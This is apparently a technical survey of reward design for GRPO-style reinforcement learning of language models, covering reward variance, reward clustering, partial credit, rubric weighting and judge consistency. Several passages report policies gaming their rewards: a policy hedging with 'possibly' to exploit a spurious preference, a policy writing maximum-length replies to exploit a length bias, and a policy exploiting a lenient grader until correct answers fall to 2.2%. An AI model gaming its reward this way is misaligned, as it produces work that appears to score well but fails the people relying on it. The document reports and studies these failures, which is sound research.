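Small groups weaken this effect because their answers so often all get the same score on very easy and very hard prompts. The weight in the next table is how much a small gain in success rate counts. For groups of eight, it is the average push in the first table divided by $16p(1-p)$.

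| Success rate | Weight in a very large group | Weight in a group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 2.4 |

A gain in success rate counts five times as much at 99% as at 50% when the group of sampled answers is very large, but only 1.4 times as much in a group of eight.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, does not divide by the standard deviation, because its developers argue that doing so gives too much weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Without the division, the weight is the same at every success rate, and training maximizes the average success rate itself. The advantages also reflect the size of the score gaps again, so the 9 among the 8s gets 0.875 and the 10 among the 1s gets 7.875. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three algorithms by how they use the group's standard deviation.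 GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero.

Dropping the division also makes the size of the update depend on the units of the reward, and lets prompts with widely spread scores dominate the batch. It brought no benefit in the tool-calling experiment with GDPO. Comparisons are easy to get wrong too, because the change alters the size of the updates and may call for a new learning rate. In one of Koyluoglu's setups, doubling the learning rate lowered the accuracy of ordinary GRPO from 41.0% to 36.9%, a larger difference than most of the methods in this section produce.

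### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Rewards can be too similar to be useful even if no two are exactly equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers, which equals half the average squared margin between two random answers:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

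Low variance flattens the training objective. For one prompt, the gradient of the average reward is $\mathbb{E}[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi]$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its length is at most $\sqrt{\text{Var}(r)}$ times a factor that does not depend on the reward. A small gradient at the start does not prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well. Their theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount. With everything else equal, that minimum is proportional to

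$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. The theorem applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training.

High accuracy does not prevent this. A model that scores the four answers about the sky 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 ranks them perfectly. Its scores have a variance of 0.0001 under the reference policy, compared with 1 for the true qualities, so the minimum time is about 22 times as long.

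Razin and colleagues' second theorem, which assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Training can be fast even with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

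To test the theory, they used a strong reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgment. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. Another reward model kept the true ranking of answers but shrank the gaps between their scores. They put all the reward models on a common scale and used each to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

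| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the strongest, at 0.94. These correlations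 are based on only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly.

The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. In longer runs with the weaker reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, a sign of reward hacking. Similarly, in a test with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and its own scores rose the most, but this gain did not carry over to the true reward.

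These training runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The best argument for keeping GRPO's division is that it would undo a uniform shrinking of the gaps between scores, but it cannot restore differences that rounding has removed.

A judge that gives most answers scores near the top of the scale also produces low variance. If all scores in a group lie within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum possible score, no two differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so their variance is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$. For scores between 0.95 and 1, this bound is about 0.0006.

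Suppose half the reward is a pass-or-fail result and half is such a judge's score. In a group with both passes and failures, a pass is worth 0.5 and the judge can add at most 0.025, so the judge has little effect on the update. If every answer passes, only the judge's small differences remain, and GRPO scales them up until they affect the update about as much as pass-or-fail differences would.

Adding a finer score to a pass/fail reward does not always help. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write plans that a frozen second model turned into programs. The programs passed 52.3% of the time when the reward was only the test result, and 51.6% when a reward model's score for the plan made up half of the reward. When the researchers multiplied that score by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate, the pass rate rose to 54.9%.

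### Partial credit for near misses

A finer reward can turn a uniform group into a mixed one. Koyluoglu also trained a research agent whose reports earn credit for each rubric criterion they meet, and only 1.1% of its groups were uniform. However, the spread of scores was similar on most questions, which made it harder to pick the most useful questions. He suggests that partial credit works best when wrong answers usually earn little of it, such as when a program's reward is the share of tests it passes and faulty programs pass few.

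Partial credit is most useful when full success is rare. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools to answer questions about images. One tool marks points on a chart. At first, a mark earned full credit if it was within 10 pixels of the right place and nothing otherwise. On a chart of 512 by 384 pixels, a random mark lands that close 0.16% of the time, so in 99% of groups of eight random marks, every mark earns zero.

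Dong and colleagues replaced this with a reward that falls steadily with the distance $d$:

$$s = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

For points, the tolerance $T$ is a quarter of the image's diagonal, or 160 pixels on this chart. A mark 40 pixels away scores 0.75 and one 80 pixels away scores 0.5, so the policy can learn to place marks closer to the target before it hits it. Average use of the point-marking tool rose from 0.23 to 0.64 calls per sample.

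The effect on finished answers was smaller. On ChartQA-Pro, a test of questions about charts, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.1%, and the average number of calls to all tools rose from 2.43 to 2.65. The new reward had more levels than the old one, but it also accepted marks up to 16 times as far away. A pass-or-fail reward with a wider target would also have produced more mixed groups early in training. Testing one would show how much of the gain came from the extra levels.

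## Can a reward be too fine?

Partial credit helps a policy when its answers are wrong by different amounts. But when several answers are equally right, a fine-grained score can teach the policy differences that do not exist. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) demonstrates this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tennis tournament has singles and doubles events, so several answers are equally correct. The table shows the scores that two popular reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, gave to seven of the eight names tested. The last column gives the advantages that GRPO would compute from the Skywork scores if these seven answers formed one group.

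| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM | GRPO advantage (Skywork) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 | 1.29 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 | 1.24 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 | 0.49 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 | −0.35 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 | −0.75 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 | −0.81 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 | −1.11 |

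Hsieh and Strýcová won the women's doubles together, yet their Skywork scores are 6.5 points apart. GRPO would make both men's doubles champions, Cabal and Farah, less likely, and it would penalise Farah more than Sock, who did not win. Under the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{18}$, about 66 million.

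Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. Random errors would partly cancel out over many updates, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the policy can learn whatever raises that score (here, perhaps, a player's fame). *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a similar effect, in which rewording two answers reverses the reward model's ranking even though their meaning and people's preference between them stay the same.

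### Discriminative ability and specificity

A reward model should score better answers higher and equally good answers the same. Viswanathan and colleagues measure these separately, as discriminative ability $D$ and specificity $S$. Two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so both measures use a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and any gap up to that size counts as a tie:

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid a \text{ is better than } b\big)$$

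$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid a \text{ and } b \text{ are equally good}\big)$$

Oversensitivity is $1 - S$, where $S$ is specificity. On the Wimbledon prompt, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% with a tolerance of 3 points. ArmoRM has a discriminative ability of 58% and a specificity of 19% with a tolerance of 0.008. Most reward-model benchmarks contain only pairs in which one answer is better, so a model can do very well on them even if its specificity is close to zero.

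### Why a threshold can do better than the raw score

The main theoretical result assumes that true quality comes in a few discrete classes. The simplest case has two classes, good and bad, whose average scores differ by $s$. Each answer's score is its class average plus an error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Because the errors are this small, the raw score never ranks a bad answer above a good one.

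If we measure scores in units of $s$, the difference between two errors lies between −1 and 1 and follows a triangular distribution with its peak at zero. Two equally good answers differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The gap between a good and a bad answer is 1 plus such a difference, and it fails to exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon^2/2$. Therefore

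$$S(\varepsilon) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2, \qquad D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

$$\frac{D(\varepsilon) + S(\varepsilon)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \frac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$$

With no tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect but specificity is zero, so their average is 1/2. The average peaks at 5/6, or about 0.83, when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 2/3. A threshold halfway between the two classes does better. It scores every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, so both measures and their average equal 1.

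The threshold has to be in the right place, though. If it fails half the good answers, discriminative ability drops to 0.5 and specificity to 0.75 (if the classes are equally common), for an average of 0.63. The raw score's disadvantage also shrinks with more classes. With four equally common classes, its best average rises to 0.90, because half of the unequal pairs are then more than one class apart.

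A limit on how many differences people can perceive does not sort answers into classes, though Viswanathan and colleagues defend discrete classes on those grounds. A reader may be unable to tell a first answer from a second, or the second from a third, and still clearly prefer the third to the first. Wherever a developer draws a boundary between classes, it separates some answers that are practically equal.

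The assumption of small errors matters just as much. Suppose instead that the errors follow a normal distribution and the gap between the classes is twice their standard deviation. The raw score now orders 92% of good-bad pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. The threshold orders 71% correctly and 3% wrongly, and ties the rest. Breaking those ties at random would give 84% correct, so the threshold has discarded useful information. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold still has the higher average of the two measures, avoiding false differences and finding true ones, at every tolerance below the gap between the classes. At the least favorable tolerance, though, its advantage shrinks toward zero as the errors become small relative to that gap. The average also weights the two measures equally, and a developer may reasonably weight them differently.

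### When errors dominate the reward

As the previous section explained, a reward with low variance can make training slow. Viswanathan and colleagues respond that variance helps only if it comes from differences in quality. In their model with two classes and evenly spread errors, the share of the variance that comes from errors is

$$\frac{1/12}{p(1-p) + 1/12}$$

where $p$ is the share of good answers. The share is 25% when half the answers are good, 48% when 90% are, and 89% when 99% are. The reward model has not changed, but as the policy improves, more of what it learns from is error. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies these errors.

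### How reward clustering works

In practice, developers do not know where one class ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate this with reward clustering, which needs no extra training of the reward model. For each answer in a group, the reward model computes four scores with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network each time. The standard deviation of these scores serves as a rough measure of the model's uncertainty about the answer's score. For two answers, let $d$ be the difference between their scores and $u$ the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the two rewards lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other is

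$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d+\Delta}{u}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\Delta}{u}\right)$$

The algorithm then merges answers into clusters, starting with the most similar, as long as this probability exceeds a cutoff $p^*$ for every pair in a cluster. It ranks the clusters by average score and gives each answer its cluster's rank as the new reward. The extra scores made GRPO runs about 15% longer.

For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ is 10 points and $p^*$ is 0.8. If dropout changes the scores only slightly, the seven Wimbledon answers form two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper one and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis in the lower one. Clustering removes the false differences among the first three, but Cabal, who had scored above the two wrong names, Sock and Hingis, now ties with them.

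When scores have no natural gaps, the clusters can be arbitrary. With the same $\Delta$, scores of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 can be split into {0, 4} and {8, 12, 16}. Answers scoring 4 and 8 are then one rank apart, while answers scoring 8 and 16 have the same rank. Replacing scores with ranks also removes the distances between clusters, so a terrible answer may be only one rank below a mediocre one.

Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model using just 13 handwritten prompts. Varying the number of dropout scores from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, possibly because $\Delta$ accounts for most of the effect. If so, a fixed distance without dropout might do about as well. The dropout comparison is hard to interpret, however, because its average for the two measures at the default setting (70.9%) does not match the main result (74.9%).

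### Results on questions with several correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 102 prompts called Ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The set makes up one sixth of the benchmark's total score. A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

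Viswanathan and colleagues ran four reward models on this set, with a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's score range. Each cell shows the result for raw scores first, then for clustered scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Accuracy test | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% | 52.0% → 62.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% | 46.1% → 40.2% |
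| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% | 44.1% → 59.8% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% | 20.6% → 54.9% |

Clustering raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity by 1.5 to 11.4 points for all four models, but made all of them much worse on the accuracy test. For Skywork V1, discriminative ability fell by only 1.8 points while accuracy fell by 24.5, because a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt. On a quarter of the prompts, at least one correct answer no longer scores above every wrong one after clustering. The benchmark's own score for Ties, which weights accuracy at 60% and margin at 40%, fell for every model.

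Simpler methods did not solve the problem. Averaging four dropout scores left Skywork V1's specificity at 42.2%, as expected if its preferences among equal answers are consistent rather than random. Splitting the answers to each prompt at the median score, which always passes half of them however many are correct, raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%.

### A false preference for hedging

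A benchmark can't show whether a policy would exploit these differences, so Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They collected answers to prompts with checkable instructions, then sorted the answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the training pairs contrasted a correct answer with a wrong one in the same tone. The rest contrasted a hedged answer with an equally correct confident one and labeled the hedged one as better. These spurious pairs made up 10% of one data set and 20% of another.

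With the raw scores from either reward model, the policy improved at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% spurious pairs, it also began to hedge heavily. Asked to solve a riddle, it first answered that it was "most likely a Casino", and by step 112 it was inserting "possibly" throughout its answer. With clustered rewards, the policy hedged only a little more than before and kept its ability to follow instructions. Its answers to the riddle at steps 64 and 112 were identical. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% spurious pairs but failed badly with 20%.

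The timing fits the calculation above. Suppose a correct answer earns 4 points and hedging adds 1. While some answers in a group are wrong, correctness has the larger effect. Once all eight answers are correct and half of them hedge, GRPO gives the hedged answers an advantage of 0.94 and the others −0.94, the same advantages it gives right and wrong answers when half the group is correct. Clustering treats all eight answers as tied if $\Delta$ is large enough to cover the 1 point for hedging.

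The experiment suits the method because it was designed to make the spurious preference weaker than the preference for correct answers. Spurious preferences also occur in practice, though. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. If such a bias is as large as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, clustering cannot separate the bias from the preference for correct answers.

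### Training with four real reward models

In the most realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half came from mathematics and instruction-following data sets, and half were real user requests. They used the same four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per setting, and tested the policies on MATH, GSM8K (easier mathematics problems) and IFEval (instruction following). The table gives average MATH accuracy, plus or minus the standard deviation. The untrained policy scored 47.2%.

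| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Across all three tests, clustering was better in 10 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Viswanathan and colleagues treat a difference as significant when the two results are further apart than their standard deviations can explain. Ten improvements are far more than chance would produce, but the claim of no losses is weak. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered average accuracy on MATH by 18 points, but the three runs varied so much that this does not count as significantly worse. The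 figures are consistent with two runs near 50% and one near 1%. They report that in the failed run, the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the actual question, a failure that also occurred with raw rewards.

On MATH, clustering helped most where training on the raw rewards made the policy worse. It reduced the loss with GRM under the weaker KL penalty and with ArmoRM under both penalties, but the policies still scored below the untrained one. With Skywork V1, where training on the raw rewards already worked, clustering added only 0.7 to 1.6 points. The stronger KL penalty also helped a lot without clustering, raising the score from training on GRM's raw rewards from 39.5% to 48.5%.

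All these policies started from one base model, and other models may respond differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking while Qwen models of similar size did not. In another experiment, even random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics by 21.4 points but did little to improve Llama's. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also go much worse when the reward model comes from a different model family than the policy. No independent replication or rebuttal of reward clustering seems to have appeared.

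### Is the problem the reward or GRPO?

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation might bring some of the same benefit as clustering. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing it improved the quality and diversity of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of errors. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reported faster improvement and a higher peak without the division, in a single diagnostic run.

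The same problem occurs in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a policy trained on HPSv2, a model that rates images, began to produce heavily oversaturated pictures around step 160 while its scores kept rising. *Pref-GRPO* attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which magnified small differences because HPSv2's scores within a group were very close together. Training was more stable when the reward came from comparing pairs of images.

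Dropping the division weakens a false preference relative to real differences but does not remove it. In the hedging example, the hedged answers would still have a positive advantage whenever all eight were correct. Clustering would remove the false preference, but it would also produce more zero-variance groups and might slow learning, a risk that Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge. Another approach is to train on ties directly. For DPO, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that this makes a model rely less on spurious features.

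### Yes-or-no rewards for empathy

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for coarser rewards. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model for emotional conversation. One of their reward models, WorldPM-72B, estimated the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. They used this probability directly as the reward in some training runs and converted it to a yes-or-no reward in others. WorldPM chose the better reply in 98% of test pairs, but it had learned to favor long replies, and when the probability was used directly, the policy soon wrote replies of the maximum length.

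The yes-or-no reward worked better than the probability, but it only delayed this reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues do not say by how much. A likely reason for the delay is that once the reward model prefers a reply to the reference, making it longer does not raise the reward. Extra length can still help a reply become preferred, however. A separate experiment in *CoRPO* (2025) also points toward coarser rewards, since training worked better with a four-point scale than with a ten-point one.

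A coarse reward does not prevent exploitation if its errors let wrong answers pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training with an accept-or-reject grader that accepted some wrong answers. The share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The policy already exploited the grader often before this training, which made the exploitation easy to reinforce.

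### When fine differences help

The strongest counterevidence comes from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which added fine scores to a pass-or-fail checker for mathematics. Its method, HERO, splits each group of answers into those that pass and those that fail. It then rescales a reward model's scores within each part, so that failing answers get rewards in a band around 0 and passing ones in a band around 1. It also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. On problems with hard-to-check answers, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

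HERO's gain does not contradict the case for discretization, because it does not show that scoring equally good answers differently helps. HERO adds differences among answers that the checker scores the same, but the checker often marks correct answers as wrong. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the version used in training recognized only 38.6% of correct answers. Many rejected answers were therefore better than other rejected answers, and the reward model could tell some of them apart. HERO's rescaling could do harm when all the answers are equally good, since it stretches even the smallest gap across the whole band.

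*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains the reward model to widen the gaps between similar answers. It argues that random errors cancel out over the data, while real differences in quality do not. But a consistent preference for hedging or length would not cancel out either, and wider gaps would make it stronger.

Whether fine differences help therefore depends on what causes them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends continuous rewards for hard problems, where a pass-or-fail reward would give every attempt a zero. It describes them as safer the closer the measured quantity is to the actual goal. When a model has to mark an object in an image, the overlap between the marked area and the object's true area is nearly the goal. The share of tests that a program passes is riskier, because the policy can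 raise it by exploiting weak tests.

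## How many levels should a rubric or judge score have?

Developers who train on open-ended answers often use an LLM judge as the source of the reward, and they have to choose its scale. In one common design, the judge reads the whole answer and gives it a single mark, for example from 1 to 10. In the other, the judge decides for each criterion in a rubric whether the answer meets it, and a program adds up the points:

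$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the number of points the criterion is worth. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a compromise in which each criterion has several levels, each with a written description.

### Which faults tie?

Suppose a user has had chest pain for twenty minutes and asks what to do. Answer P doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance, and answer Q is full of jargon.

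| Criterion | Equal points | Unequal points | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user not to drive | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

With equal points, both answers score 0.8, so training treats a dangerous omission and awkward style as equally bad. Unequal points separate them, giving P 0.58 and Q 0.92, but also create new ties. An answer that mentions the ambulance but neither a heart attack nor driving also loses five points, so it ties with P.

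Five yes-or-no verdicts can combine in 32 ways. Equal points reduce these to 6 different scores, and the unequal points reduce them to 13. Points of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would give each combination its own score, but the 16-point criterion would then outweigh the other four together. To break every tie, a developer has to decide how much worse one fault is than another.

The points also determine how often each fault survives training. Because the reward is a sum, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal policy splits into one factor per criterion. If the reference policy meets the criteria independently of one another, training multiplies the odds of meeting criterion $k$ by

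$$e^{w_k/(\beta W)}$$

where $W$ is the total number of points. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the reference policy meets each criterion half the time. With equal points, the trained policy fails each criterion 12% of the time. With the unequal points, it leaves out the ambulance only 1.5% of the time but uses jargon 30% of the time.

A judge that gives a single overall mark makes these trade-offs itself. It might give P a 3 and Q an 8 without anyone having to set points. But the developer can't see how the judge weighed the faults, and the judge may weigh them differently in the next answer.

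### Comparing the designs in training

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with both designs and two rewards of their own. They tested the policies on 500 questions about the heart.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria | 39.6% |
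| Single overall mark | 41.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 49.8% |
| Complexity-aware reward | 50.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the two common designs did about equally well. The two new rewards did clearly better, although they too start from yes-or-no verdicts. If $s$ is the share of points an answer earns after penalties and $n$ is the number of criteria, the complexity-aware reward is

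$$20\, s^{1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the bonus for long rubrics. But each update used six answers to a single prompt, so $n$ was the same for all of them, and GRPO's normalization cancels both the bonus and the factor of 20. The exponent of 1.2 doesn't break ties either, and only makes the steps near full marks larger than those near zero. The hybrid reward has a similar effect because it gives up to 15 points for meeting the criteria and adds 5 for a flawless answer. With five equal criteria, meeting the last one is worth 8 points instead of 3. The new rewards also treat penalties differently and use the rubric's own points instead of fixed weights for four categories. Any of these changes could explain the gain, but having more levels probably doesn't.

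In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tested finer rewards more directly. They trained a small model to rewrite questions for a search engine and changed only the reward. The yes-or-no reward depended on whether a passage with the answer appeared near the top of the results, and the banded reward had a few steps. The continuous reward gave credit for the number and rank of such passages and penalized rewrites that dropped words from the question. The last reward added a rubric of four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2 by a judge. The middle column shows how often eight rewrites by the untrained model received different rewards.

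| Reward | Groups with different rewards | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Yes or no | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Banded | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Continuous plus rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% |

The two coarsest rewards produced rewriters that did no better than a model prompted with a few examples, which reached 67.9%. The continuous reward gave GRPO far more groups to learn from, but the policy did only as well as searching with the original question. Adding the rubric hardly changed the share of useful groups but raised the success rate by about two points. More than half of the groups still tied under both rewards, so the gain probably came from what the rubric measured rather than from fewer ties.

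### A four-point scale against a ten-point one

*CoRPO* includes an ablation that compares rating scales of different lengths, although the policy being trained gives the ratings, not a judge. The policy started as the open model Qwen3-8B and learned to check solutions that the model had written before this training. For each problem, it rated one correct and one wrong solution, and its reward depended on how far it rated the correct one above the wrong one. One version allowed ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The other allowed whole numbers from 0 to 10, which the researchers call a ten-point scale although it has eleven values.

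| Measure | Ten-point scale | Four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Code: average accuracy over 16 attempts (mean@16) | 37% | 56% |
| Code: right at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) | 85% | 83% |
| Mathematics: mean@16 | 50% | 53% |
| Mathematics: pass@16 | 82% | 82% |

The policies trained on code, so mathematics tests how well the skill transfers. With the shorter scale, the policy became much more reliable on code, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell by two points. That is about four of 196 test problems and could be chance.

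The two scales differ in more than their number of levels. The four-point scale has no neutral value, and a negative rating commits the policy to "wrong". On the 0-to-10 scale, a policy can give both solutions a 5. Picking a winner at random would be right half the time, so an average of 37% suggests that the policy often rated both solutions the same or gave no valid rating. The conversion from ratings to rewards may also have differed. *CoRPO* attributes the weaker result to small partial credits, which the four-point version avoids by grouping the rating gaps into four reward values. Adding a 0 to the four-point scale and retraining would help show how much of the gain came from the missing neutral value.

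With graded rewards, unlike pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO can also reinforce a failure because the other answers in its group scored even lower. In one group from the experiments, the average reward was −1.125, so training reinforced an answer that had rated the wrong solution higher and earned −1. In an early batch, 18% of all answers were failures with a positive advantage. *CoRPO* prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below the reward that separates right from wrong, which is 0 here. Compared with ordinary GRPO on the four-point scale, this lowered average accuracy on code from 67.1% to 65.5% and raised it on mathematics from 60.2% to 61.7%. Reinforcing the less bad failures therefore did little measurable harm in this case.

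### How repeatable is a ten-point score?

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured in *ODRPO* how much a judge's scores change when it scores the same answers again. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 30-billion-parameter judge scored every answer 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They then calculated Kendall's $W$, which treats the 16 scorings as separate rankings of the eight answers. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

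The median was 0.614. The average rank correlation between two scorings follows from $W$ and the number of scorings $m$:

$$\frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{16 \times 0.614 - 1}{15} \approx 0.59$$

Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a $W$ of at least 0.9. Some of the disagreement may not matter, because eight answers from one model are often about equally good and so have no true order.

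For other answers, the standard deviation of the 16 scores reached about 4.5, the maximum on this scale, which requires half the scores to be 1 and half to be 10. This is probably because the judge is instructed to give the lowest score to an answer that violates any of five requirements, such as accuracy or safety, so a different judgment on one requirement can move an answer from the top of the scale to the bottom.

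GRPO normalizes scores within each group of answers, so an error in one score affects every answer in the group. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same judge score groups of answers twice and found that the two sets of scores could push the policy in opposite directions.

### Splitting a score into thresholds

To limit the damage, Patel and colleagues turn each score into a series of pass-or-fail questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? They compute a GRPO advantage for each threshold and add them up:

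$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if answer $i$ scores at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\mu_k$ is the share of answers in the group that score at least $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of $r_i^{(k)}$ across the group, and $w_k$ is the threshold's weight.

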